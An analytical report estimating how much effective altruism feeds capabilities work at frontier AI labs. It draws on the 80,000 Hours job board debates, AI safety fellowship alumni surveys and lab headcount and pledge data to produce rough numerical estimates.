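Visitors to the job board can go straight to an employer's application page without reading any of this advice, so in May 2023 Ellen asked 80,000 Hours to put a warning on the OpenAI and Anthropic listings.

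Another user complained that the board mixed jobs that were useful in themselves with jobs listed mainly for career capital, and that readers couldn't tell them apart. This user polled effective altruists on Twitter and received 140 votes. Fifty-five per cent said they had not known about this mix and thought it important, while the other answers got about 15 per cent each. If one of those answers was for people who had not known but did not mind, about 70 per cent had been unaware. Respondents to a critic's poll are not a fair sample of the board's users, but many visitors find 80,000 Hours through search engines and advertising, and they probably knew even less about how it chose its listings.

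Staff replied that they could not separate the two kinds of job, because almost any job offers both some impact and some experience. But they rewrote their explanation of the listings and planned to mark the employers they thought most promising. In September 2023 the critic said the problem was mostly resolved.

Ellen was less satisfied. He had reported several lab vacancies that he thought helped the companies grow. 80,000 Hours removed one, for a software engineer on a human data team, because it looked more focused on capabilities than when staff had first seen it. He said the board still listed jobs for prompt engineers, IT support staff and a research engineer working on products. The research engineer job is capabilities work under the middle definition. If Ellen described the listings correctly, 80,000 Hours was advertising at least a few capabilities jobs at the time.

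In July 2024 a developer at the forum LessWrong who writes as Raemon called on 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board. He cited OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised, its agreements to silence former employees, and Altman's reported lack of candour with the company's directors. Raemon accepted that some people might do good work at OpenAI, but he thought this took unusual skill and knowledge of the company, and that a public job board was a bad way to find such people. He also opposed listing Anthropic jobs, though he considered that case less clear.

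Conor Barnes, who runs the board, answered that a listing does not endorse the employer. He too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe, and had recently limited the board's OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the jobs the company advertised. He argued that security staff would still do useful work even at a reckless company, because it would be worse if its models were stolen.

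Raemon then asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI called a capabilities job "alignment". He gave a 60 per cent chance that one current vacancy for an alignment researcher was mostly capabilities work. Barnes relied on OpenAI's description of the team, which he did not expect to be a straightforward lie. He said he might stop listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if the company gave safety less weight in its stated goals.

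In a later exchange, a critic claimed that the board listed dozens of lab jobs, some of them in capabilities development. Barnes replied that the organisation's policy was not to post capabilities jobs at frontier companies, and asked for examples. The critic gave none and argued instead that all safety research at these companies is for show. In August 2026 the user who had run the Twitter poll added a note that the board looked misleading again, but did not say why.

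### What the board carries now

80,000 Hours marks all its listings at the three leading labs as safety, policy and security roles only. Its page of featured employers recently had 39 open roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. Those 95 roles were about a third of the 279 counted on the page, which had no figure for several other employers, including the UK's AI Security Institute. In November 2024 the job board had 39 roles at Anthropic and 16 at OpenAI. OpenAI's number has risen since Barnes tightened the rules, perhaps simply because the company now advertises more safety and security jobs.

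80,000 Hours' job board as a whole is also moving towards AI. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that staff would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, citing the speed of recent AI progress.

People can find the same vacancies on other sites. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which gets most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers adviser, Probably Good, has carried an Anthropic job securing the hardware on which the company trains its models, at $405,000 a year. In August 2026 it also listed an Anthropic research scientist job studying recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems help build better ones, at $350,000 to $850,000. The board classed both as safety and policy jobs and labelled them for direct impact and career capital. The first is security work.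 The second is safety work if the researcher measures self-improvement to warn people about it, but the same findings could help a lab achieve it.

Under the narrow and middle definitions, a correctly labelled listing on 80,000 Hours' board does not advertise capabilities work, but under the broad definition all 95 listings do.

### Does listing these jobs do harm?

A commenter on Raemon's post asked who would do good safety work at OpenAI but needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about the job. OpenAI is the most famous company in the field, so anyone suited to its safety teams should already know it is hiring. The commenter suspected that a listing mostly affects people who are undecided, by giving them the impression that a trusted charity approves.

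There is some evidence that listings bring in good candidates. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025, its job board supplied about 21 per cent of the top candidates at the 45 employers that gave usable answers to a survey. But a famous lab gains less from such publicity than an unknown non-profit does, and the update does not give separate results for labs, so it does not resolve the commenter's doubt about OpenAI.

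Barnes can fairly say that endorsing a job is different from endorsing a company. 80,000 Hours states this in its job board's published rules, and it changed its notes on the labs after Raemon's post. But the board's slogan has described its jobs as handpicked to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, which a casual visitor could easily take as approval of the employer. One participant in the discussion proposed a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours was willing to endorse. This would have made the distinction much clearer than a disclaimer does.

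Raemon's worry about misleading job titles is harder to answer. According to the board's rules, staff normally look at the details of a vacancy for less than a minute when they know the employer and the type of job well. The big labs are surely among the employers they know best. A minute is enough to spot a sales job, but probably not to find out whether an "alignment" team works mainly on product improvements. Barnes's test of waiting a year for published research is better, though people hired during that year would already be at work.

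The replaceability argument also applies to mislabelled jobs. If the person a lab chooses is better than the runner-up, filling a genuine safety job with a job board user does more good, but filling a mislabelled one does more harm. The case for the listings therefore depends heavily on how many are mislabelled, and neither side has offered a count. Barnes invited critics to report bad listings, but they have named too few vacancies to estimate a rate.

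### How many people has it placed?

80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, counting jobs, volunteer projects and grants across all causes and employers. It believes its records may miss up to two-thirds of the true total. If so, the total was at most about 430, which is also the most people the board could have sent to the labs that year.

The true number was almost certainly far lower. In November 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 55 listings, equal to about a fifth of the 264 in the board's AI safety and policy category. If they also accounted for a fifth of all placements, about 30 of the known placements would have been at those two labs, or up to 90 after allowing for missing records. This estimate is rough, because competition for lab jobs is fierce and the labs' share of placements may be well below their share of listings.

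The survey for the late-2025 update covered 91 organisations and found about 181 more placements. Some may date from earlier years, so this can't be used as a yearly figure. 80,000 Hours has published a breakdown of placements by employer, but the text of its reviews gives no total for the labs. In any case, knowing the employer would show only whether a placement meets the broad definition.

80,000 Hours also sends hiring managers lists of promising candidates for jobs in AI safety and governance. From 2023 to mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 hires that the searches had helped bring about. It does not report how many of those hires were at labs. It has since found that roughly half the people who get the jobs it runs searches for were never in its database.

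These figures exclude people who read the advice or listened to the podcast and then applied to a lab directly. They could outnumber the recorded placements, given the size of the audience. In the 2024 EA Survey, 34 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to do good, but that figure does not indicate what jobs they took. The organisation presents safety work at the labs as a success. The career stories it added to its website between 2023 and mid-2025 include those of Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

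A reader who applies for a listed safety job can also end up in another kind of job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting, during the application process, that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for different ones. It does not say how often this happens or how many applicants agree.

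## How many graduates of AI safety programmes go into capabilities work?

Published estimates of the share of AI safety fellowship alumni who work on capabilities range from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, with both extremes coming from MATS. Its 2024 alumni survey gave 1.4 per cent. In March 2026 someone writing for MATS said that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job, which implies a share of up to 10 per cent. An outside count of people from nine fellowships gave about 4.5 per cent. The survey figure leaves out two people who told MATS they worked on capabilities, so a share between 4 and 10 per cent fits the evidence for MATS better.

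These figures count programme alumni, not people from EA. Ryan Kidd of MATS has said that MATS does not fit a description of new alignment researchers as mostly ordinary science undergraduates who arrive through EA student clubs. The typical MATS fellow in summer 2024 was 27, and 12 of the roughly 90 fellows had finished a PhD.

### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had completed one of its programmes before the winter of 2023–24. Its published percentages are based on 72 replies. Forty-nine per cent of respondents, or about 35 people, were working or interning on AI alignment or control (ways to use an AI system safely even if it turns out not to be aligned). Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4 per cent, selected "working/interning on AI capabilities".

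MATS had first published a capabilities figure of 7 per cent. Kidd's comment explaining the correction implies that five people had chosen the capabilities option. Two were outside the survey's scope because they had not finished a programme before the cut-off. Another two had first answered in September 2024, too late for the data MATS used in its report, which left one person.

Adding the two late answers back gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1 per cent. Kidd thought this would be misleading because it ignores several other eligible alumni who also answered late. He is right that this makes the share slightly too high, but including every late answer would barely change it. Only three eligible alumni had chosen the capabilities option, so if ten more people had answered late, the share would be 3 out of 84, or 3.6 per cent. A little under 4 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share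 of these alumni working in capabilities. The correction also greatly lowers the ratio of people in safety jobs to people in capabilities, to 35 to 3, or about 12 to 1, although late answers from people in safety jobs would raise this somewhat.

If the respondents were a random sample of the people who might pass through such a programme, the 95 per cent confidence interval for 1 case out of 72 would run from almost 0 to about 7.5 per cent, which is roughly five times the published figure. For 3 out of 74, it would run from about 1 to 11 per cent. The rate among the early alumni themselves is less uncertain, provided that a large share of them answered.

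Neither interval allows for the possibility that people who ignored the survey had different jobs from those who answered it. Suppose there were 157 eligible alumni, so that 72 replies amounted to a response rate of 46 per cent and 85 people stayed silent. If r is the share of the silent group in capabilities work, the share among all alumni is

(1 + 85r) / 157

If 10 per cent of the silent alumni did capabilities work, the true share among all alumni would be about 6 per cent. If 20 per cent did, it would be about 11.5 per cent. For the share to reach 10 per cent, about one in six of the silent alumni would have to do such work.

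There is some reason to expect that graduates who don't answer surveys go into capabilities work at a higher rate than those who do. Someone who has left safety for a product team has little to gain from answering a safety programme's survey, and may expect the organisers to disapprove. But people also ignore surveys because they are busy, safety researchers as much as anyone. Without following up with non-respondents, we can only guess the size of the bias.

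The respondents also classified their own jobs. According to Kidd, alumni on safety teams at the large labs generally chose alignment or control, and some chose capabilities as well. So a person who selected "capabilities" may have been a safety researcher who was counting the work's side effects on capabilities. Most lab safety staff did not select it, so the survey can't provide a figure under the broad definition, which counts every lab job.

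### A follow-up five months later

MATS also followed up a later, smaller group. After the main programme, fellows can apply for an extension of about four months to finish their research. Thirty-six people took part in the April to July 2024 extension, and MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of them about five months after it ended. One of the 18 (5.6 per cent) had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety, but the sample is so small that the confidence interval extends to about 27 per cent.

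Of the 18 fellows, 11 were working full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Most fellows had wanted a job at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. Many worried that the top labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

This suggests that another reason so few early alumni were in capabilities work may be that some were willing to take such a job but couldn't get one. Of 16 fellows who described their plans at the end of the extension, about 56 per cent named a job at an existing organisation as their second choice. MATS counted technical capabilities and general engineering roles in that category without separating them from safety jobs, so it is unclear how many fellows would have accepted capabilities work. If scarce offers kept the share of alumni in capabilities work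 down in 2024, that share could rise as the labs hire more people, even if new fellows care just as much about safety.

### What public career histories show

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay analysed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, which avoids the problem of unanswered surveys. He chose programmes that could lead directly to a job. MATS was the largest, with 218 people, followed by GovAI, which works on AI governance, with 118. The others were ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBS, Tarbell and IAPS.

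A reader asked Clay how many of these people worked at frontier labs, which labs they worked at, and how many did capabilities work. He answered that he had estimated the share at 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. He offered to look at the details again if they were important.

The estimate counts everyone at a frontier lab who isn't visibly on a safety team. That may include people who don't do capabilities work, such as security engineers, policy staff, recruiters, and alignment researchers with a general job title. It also leaves out anyone who does capabilities work for a smaller AI company or sells training environments to the labs. These errors push the figure in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the total which is larger.

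Clay worked quickly and advised readers to treat his results as a rough indication. He used AI tools to extract the data and judged for himself who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. He found only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, so he may have missed some who moved to product teams and stopped mentioning it, though a competitive research fellowship looks good on most CVs.

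His sample also includes people who were still on a fellowship at the time, which lowers the share without showing where graduates go. Many people who move from one programme to the next have the same effect. Seventy-two people, or 11 per cent, did another fellowship afterwards, including 7 per cent of those from MATS and 20 per cent of those from ERA.

People who attend more than one programme also make the pipeline harder to measure, because adding up the alumni that each programme reports would count them twice. Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. The nine programmes in Clay's table add up to 665, which is 18 more than his total, presumably because some people attended two of them.

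### Where the 8-to-1 ratio comes from

In his comment on the survey, Kidd wrote that MATS staff were also looking up where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. That research is probably the source of the 8-to-1 ratio. The person who gave the ratio in 2026 wrote of "our alumni" and attributed it to MATS's longitudinal career data, which tracks the same people over time, but did not give the number of people or the definitions used.

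In one call for applications, MATS said that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026, it put the share at about 80 per cent for alumni in general and said that it had trained 446 fellows. If 80 per cent are in safety and the ratio is 8 to 1, then 10 per cent, or about 45 of the 446 fellows, would be in capabilities.

The true number may be lower, though still in the tens, because the ratio covers people employed in each kind of role, whereas the 80 per cent may include independent researchers and doctoral students. If only 60 per cent of alumni held safety jobs, the same ratio would mean that 7.5 per cent worked in capabilities, or about 33 people.

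According to both calls for applications, about 10 per cent of alumni have also co-founded AI safety start-ups. This figure is separate from the share in capabilities work, though the two are easy to confuse. MATS probably counts most of these founders within its 80 per cent. Otherwise the founders, the other safety workers and the people in capabilities would account for every graduate, leaving none who were studying, unemployed or working in another field.

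### Shorter courses

Five-week bootcamps and online courses reach people earlier, and their organisers usually report progress towards safety work but not how many people went into capabilities. ARENA, which trains people in London in the machine-learning skills needed for safety research, surveyed all 26 participants when its eighth course ended in June 2026. Six had full-time safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were in a hiring process for an alignment role, eight were applying for such roles and five planned to. The last was heading for work combining AI safety with biosecurity.

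No participants told ARENA that they were going into capabilities work, but they gave their plans to the organisers on the last day, when most had no job yet. An earlier round, ARENA 6.0, had a similar limitation, because only four participants had confirmed offers when it ended. The jobs that participants who left without one find over the next year or two matter most for measuring the pipeline.

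Those later jobs matter because much of what ARENA teaches would be useful on a capabilities team. Participants build a small language model from scratch and implement RLHF. Their average confidence in building an agent with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF, rose from 2.9 to 7.6 out of 10. ARENA looks for applicants who are likely to pursue safety "rather than general AI development". MATS tries to select for commitment partly through pay. Kidd has argued that it makes sense to pay less than technology internships do, because accepting a lower salary is a sign that someone shares the programme's aims. Such selection could keep the share of alumni in capabilities work low whatever they learn, and neither programme compares its alumni with similar people who didn't attend.

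Introductory courses accept far more people. The online alignment course from which BlueDot Impact grew made offers to 342 of its 450 applicants in one round. Its organisers estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they were accepted, and later counted how many were doing so. This is a sensible way to measure entry into safety work, but it is much less useful for measuring entry into capabilities work, because it counts both a pretraining engineer and a schoolteacher as people who don't work on safety. Even a low rate of entry into capabilities work could matter at this scale, since 3 per cent of 342 would be about ten people from a single round.

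### Why the figures differ

| Source | Date | People counted | Who counts as being in capabilities work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, as Kidd corrected it | 2024 | 72 alumni who replied in time | People who selected "working/interning on AI capabilities" | 1 person, 1.4% |
| The same survey with two late answers | 2024 | 74 alumni | As above | 3 people, 4.1% |
| MATS extension follow-up | December 2024 | 18 of 36 fellows | People in technical roles outside safety at a frontier lab | 1 person, 5.6% |
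| Clay | About 2025 | 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes | Everyone at a frontier lab who is not explicitly on a safety team | About 30 people, 4.5% |
| MATS career data | March 2026 | MATS alumni, number not given | People whose jobs MATS classed as capabilities | 1 for every 8 in safety; at most about 10% if 80% are in safety |
| ARENA 8.0 | June 2026 | 26 participants on the last day | People who reported a capabilities job or plans for one | None |

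Part of the gap between Clay's figure and the MATS ratio may come from the mix of programmes in his sample. Talos and IAPS prepare people mainly for policy work, and Tarbell trains journalists, so few of their alumni are likely to become engineers at a lab. If 10 per cent of the MATS alumni in the sample held the lab jobs Clay counted, they would make up about 22 of his 30 people, and the other eight would be about 2 per cent of the remaining 429 alumni. Clay's figure is therefore compatible with a MATS share of 10 per cent, provided that MATS alumni were more likely than the others to hold these jobs.

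The time since graduation also affects the result. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone leaves a programme for a safety job, that 2 per cent of those still in safety move to capabilities each year, and that nobody moves back. After one year, 2 per cent of the group would be in capabilities work, and after five years nearly 10 per cent would be. A survey in the first year and a search of public profiles in the fifth would give different figures, both accurate, so a programme's figures need to include the time since graduation. MATS's 2024 survey, taken months or a few years after people had finished, could not include moves they made in 2025.

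The ratio of safety to capabilities workers is especially sensitive to how MATS classifies borderline jobs. If 80 per cent of alumni work in safety and 10 per cent in capabilities, reclassifying one in ten of the safety workers as capabilities workers changes the shares to 72 and 18 per cent and halves the ratio from 8:1 to 4:1.

Such borderline cases may be common. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd described the AI safety community's main strategy as building AI systems that speed up alignment research more than they speed up capabilities research. The host, Nathan Labenz, replied that this sounded uncomfortably close to recursive self-improvement. An alumnus who builds an automated alignment researcher at a lab aims to improve safety, but the same system might be good at designing more capable models. MATS would probably class the job as safety work, but a critic might well class it as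 capabilities work.

People who run a programme also have an interest in how such cases are decided. MATS deserves some credit here, since the 8-to-1 ratio is much less flattering than its own survey result. Hiring an outside evaluator helps, but the evaluator is not always very independent. Holton and Yagudin, in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, evaluated a research programme at its organisers' request. They disclosed that both directors of their firm, Arb Research, were alumni of the camp and had friends in the community. The organisers, who could comment before publication, included Remmelt Ellen, the critic of safety research at the labs.

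Under the broad definition, the share for MATS would be higher than the table suggests, because its alumni include safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS has said that more than 200 alumni work on safety or security at those three labs and other employers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several non-profits. The total doesn't show how many work at the labs.

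## How many people at the frontier labs came from effective altruism?

No frontier lab has published the share of its staff who came from effective altruism, and nobody outside the labs appears to have measured it. Headcounts, programme records and a few public signs of ties to EA allow a rough estimate. About 80 to 400 people from EA or an AI safety programme probably do technical work outside the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the number is likely nearer 200. Most of them would be at Anthropic.

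This counts engineers and researchers who aren't on a safety team. It comes close to the middle definition of capabilities work, although it includes some security engineers and excludes salespeople and most executives.

### How large are the labs and their safety teams?

Anthropic's headcount is the best documented, because the company disclosed it to investors before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site that draws on the prospectus, reports about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* also reports from the filing that headcount grew more than fivefold. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) puts the total at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, so over half of the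 growth came in 2026.

Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, technical employees fell from 61 to 56 per cent of staff in a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Fifty-six per cent of 5,300 is about 2,970 people.

Outside estimates of headcount can be quite inaccurate. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data firm that relies largely on online profiles. Revelio estimated that Anthropic had 1,314 people at the end of 2024, 40 per cent more than the figure in the prospectus. The site also gives the company's latest annual growth as 13.4 per cent, although its own headcounts imply 143 per cent, so its other numbers need caution too.

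OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which cited a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. The company planned to hire mostly for product development, engineering, research and sales. Its current headcount is probably between those two figures.

Google DeepMind's size is harder to establish because it is a division of a much larger company. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, provides an indirect clue in what she calls "a rough estimate" of how the labs divide their staff. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent.

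If Olson used headcounts of about 4,500 for OpenAI and 2,300 for Anthropic, that leaves roughly 4,200 for Google DeepMind and xAI together. The estimate below assumes 4,000 people at Google DeepMind, which is a guess, and the true number could easily be a few thousand higher.

Olson counts 373 safety staff, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Mentat objects that the count doesn't clearly define safety work. The figure of 170 does look low compared with the more than 200 MATS alumni in safety or security jobs at the labs and elsewhere. A count based on job titles would also miss safety researchers with general titles, so 373 is probably an undercount.

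Job adverts are a poor substitute for staff lists. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, cautions that adverts describe the posts a company wants to fill. A team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing, or brand new.

### Pledges, donations and conference lists

The closest thing to a hard count of effective altruists at a lab comes from a pledge run by Giving What We Can, one of EA's founding organisations. Signatories promise to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. Almost 11,500 people have signed. The Wall Street Journal found at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among them, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). The Financial Times found more than 60, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

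Sixty people would be 1.1 per cent of Anthropic's present staff. But the 60 include people who have left, and 60 would be a smaller share of everyone who has ever worked there.

They also include people who don't do capabilities work. Infobae and Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) between them name six signatories:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive
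- Tom Brown, who runs the company's computing infrastructure
- Jack Clark, who heads its research institute on AI's effects on society
- Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that guide the behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's AI model
- Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher
- Jacob Coxon, who left and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control

Of the six people journalists named, only Amodei and Brown clearly meet the middle definition. Journalists name prominent people, so we can infer little about the other 50 or so, but these six are reason enough not to treat the pledge list as a list of capabilities workers.

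But the pledge misses many people from EA. Until 2014 it covered only donations to fight poverty in developing countries, and it still selects for people who want to give money away. Someone who came to EA through AI risk may see their job as their contribution and not sign. If one in four Anthropic employees from EA had signed, 60 signatures would imply 240 people, or 4.5 per cent of today's staff. If only about one in nine had signed, the share would be 10 per cent. That signing rate is possible if "from EA" includes everyone who once attended a student group or had a careers call, but it seems low for people with a lasting attachment to the movement.

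Donations are a much weaker sign. According to Infobae, about half of Anthropic's staff use a scheme in which the company matches their gifts to charity with extra shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the match at up to three to one, and plenty of people with no interest in EA would accept those terms. The causes employees choose would be more informative, since money for animal welfare or the prevention of AI catastrophe points to EA more strongly than money for a local hospital. Takvim mentions employees who support animal-welfare projects but gives no numbers. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so better evidence may have to wait until then.

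Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees signed up for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer's publisher gets most of its money for the magazine from Coefficient Giving. The Anthropic employees who signed up were about 1 per cent of its staff at the time. Fewer than 15 people signed up from the other four companies, which is under 0.2 per cent of their staff even if we count only the staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

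By this measure, EA is at least five times as common at Anthropic as at its competitors. Geography explains part of the gap, since many Google DeepMind staff work in London, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, is based in San Francisco. Registration is an imperfect sign of whether people came from EA. Three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters, who may have gone only to find candidates, and most people who were once active in EA don't go to a conference in any given year.

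People inside and outside Anthropic describe a strong connection to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, has written that "a lot of our employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community" (quoted in Transformer). Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, claims that the newly rich staff include a number of people who are effective altruists, are hiding it, or are at least curious about it. Neither gives a count, and Shultz's categories would be hard to count because no evidence could show that a particular employee was not hiding it.

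Another approach is to survey effective altruists about their careers, as the recurring EA Survey does. The answers can help to show how many effective altruists work in AI, but turning that into a share of lab staff requires the size of the whole movement. To take invented figures, if there were 10,000 active effective altruists and 2 per cent worked at frontier labs, that would make 200 people. The movement's actual size is very hard to measure because EA has no membership roll. The survey also misses people who joined a lab and then drifted away from the movement.

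A much larger list of names comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. Signing it suggests concern about AI, but an engineer can develop that concern by reading the news or watching what the models do at work. Counting every signatory as a product of EA would therefore include people who may never have heard of the movement.

### An estimate from programme records

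One way to estimate the total is to count the alumni of safety programmes, use the surveys and career histories to estimate how many of them work on capabilities, and add the people who entered that work without attending a programme.

MATS had 446 alumni at the start of 2026, and the best-supported estimate is that 4 to 10 per cent of them do capabilities work. Based on Christopher Clay's total of about 30 people in non-safety lab jobs, the share among the 429 people from the other eight fellowships would be about 2 per cent if the MATS share is 10 per cent, and about 5 per cent if it is 4 per cent.

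Clay found 218 MATS fellows, about half the number MATS now reports. Some of the rest graduated after his count, and some probably have no usable profile. If he found the same fraction of alumni from the other fellowships, those fellowships have about 880 alumni.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni | 446 | 446 |
| Share of them in capabilities work | 4% | 10% |
| Alumni of the other eight fellowships | 429 | 880 |
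| Share of them in capabilities work | 2% | 5% |
| Fellowship alumni in capabilities work | 26 | 89 |
| People from EA who attended no fellowship, for each alumnus | 1 | 5 |
| Total | About 50 | About 530 |

The high column is generous, because the two shares can't both be at their maximum given Clay's total. Doubling his 30 people to allow for missing profiles gives about 60 alumni, which is a reasonable middle figure.

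The least certain input is the number of people who attended no fellowship. It includes everyone who reached a lab through a student group, an online course, a careers call, a friend or a book. The labs' early staff mostly belong in this group, because they joined before a large fellowship system existed. A ratio of one such person to each fellowship alumnus is therefore probably too low. The data don't rule out a ratio above five, but with 60 alumni that would mean more than 300 other people from EA in capabilities teams, most of whom have left little public trace of the connection.

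This estimate also includes some people with no background in EA, and the programmes don't publish what fraction of their fellows have one. If half of the 60 alumni had no such background, a strict count of people from EA would be 30 lower.

### An estimate from lab headcounts

The other method starts with the labs' technical staff, removes the safety teams, and multiplies the rest by an assumed share from EA or the safety programmes:

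people from EA in capabilities work = s × (T − S)

where T is the number of technical staff, S is the number on safety teams, and s is the share of the remaining technical staff who came from EA or a programme.

T for Anthropic is based on its 56 per cent, and the same percentage is a fair guess for OpenAI, which also has a large sales force. Google DeepMind can leave much of its selling to the rest of Google, so the table uses an assumed technical share of 70 per cent. The values of S are Olson's 200 for OpenAI and a split of the remaining 170 into 100 for Anthropic and 70 for Google DeepMind. The last three columns show the results for shares of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, rounded to the nearest ten.

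| Lab | All staff | Technical | Technical, outside safety teams | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 2,970 | 2,870 | 30 | 140 | 290 |
| OpenAI | 4,500 | 2,520 | 2,320 | 20 | 120 | 230 |
| Google DeepMind | 4,000 (assumed) | 2,800 | 2,730 | 30 | 140 | 270 |
| Total | 13,800 | 8,290 | 7,920 | 80 | 400 | 790 |

The share s applies only to people outside the safety teams. Effective altruists cluster in safety work, so a share for the whole technical staff would overstate their presence elsewhere. For example, if 5 per cent of Anthropic's 2,970 technical staff came from EA, that would be about 150 people. If 50 of them made up half of a 100-person safety team, the remaining 100 would be about 3.5 per cent of the staff on other teams.

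The share probably differs between labs, and the conference list suggests it is much higher at Anthropic. The pledge count makes 5 per cent there plausible and 10 per cent possible but unlikely. With 5 per cent at Anthropic and 1 per cent at each of the other two labs, the total is about 190. With 2 and 0.5 per cent it is about 80, and with 10 and 2 per cent it is about 390. These shares are judgements based on weak evidence, but they fit it better than a uniform share does, and they give the range of 80 to 400.

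The middle figure would be much higher under the broad definition. Suppose half of the 370 safety staff at the three labs came from EA or a programme, and that the non-technical departments had the same shares as the technical ones, 5 per cent at Anthropic and 1 per cent elsewhere. That would add about 185 safety staff and 150 others, bringing the total to a little over 500. More than half of these people would work outside technical capabilities, so a critic who quotes the total should say that it includes safety and non-technical staff.

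### Why the estimates differ

The programme records give about 50 to 530 people, and the headcounts give about 80 to 790 if the same share of staff at every lab came from EA. The headcount range goes higher mainly because it isn't limited by the number of people who passed through a programme. If that share were 10 per cent, the capabilities teams would include 60 fellowship alumni and 730 other people from EA, or about 12 others for each alumnus. At the preferred figure of 190, there would be about two others for each alumnus, which is easier to believe given how many people joined before the fellowships grew.

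Both methods depend most on the same unknown, the number of people from EA who work in capabilities but never attended a programme. In the headcount method it appears as the share s, and moving s from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies the answer by ten. Errors in the other inputs change the answer much less. If OpenAI reached its planned 8,000 employees and the same share of them were technical, the pool of technical staff outside safety teams would grow by about a quarter, and so would any total based on a uniform share. Doubling the size of every safety team would shrink the pool by less than 5 per cent.

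The value of s also depends on how strictly "coming from EA" is defined. One person at Anthropic may have signed the pledge and run a student group, while a colleague listened to a few episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast before applying. Counting only people like the first could give an estimate below 1 per cent of technical staff. Including people like the second might raise it above 10 per cent, but it would then measure how well known EA is among engineers in San Francisco.

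### Compared with everyone the labs hire

Two hundred people is a small number compared with the labs' recent growth. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, which means it had roughly 1,960 employees at the start of that period. If 61 per cent of them were technical, its technical staff grew from about 1,200 to 2,970. That is an increase of about 1,770, so Anthropic alone added 200 technical people about every six weeks on average. Actual hiring was higher, because the company also replaced people who left.

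Revelio's figures, as reported by Sci-Tech Today, suggest slower technical hiring. They show 1,948 new employees at Anthropic from January to July 2026, including 623 in technical roles and 414 in sales. At that rate, the company would need about ten weeks to hire 200 technical people. Revelio and Anthropic probably classify jobs differently, but this doesn't change the comparison much.

The yearly flow from the fellowships is even smaller. If all 89 alumni in the high estimate had moved into capabilities work over five years, that would be about 18 a year. If one year's 18 had all gone to Anthropic, they would equal 1 per cent of the growth in its technical staff over the past year.

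Rapid hiring also dilutes EA's influence inside a lab, even as the number of people from EA rises. Suppose 20 per cent of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 came from EA, but only 2 per cent of the 4,360 people it has added since did. Ignoring departures, the number from EA would have grown from 188 to about 275, while their share of the staff would have fallen to about 5 per cent. Someone who knew the company in 2024 and someone who joined last month could therefore give very different but accurate accounts of how much EA there is at Anthropic.

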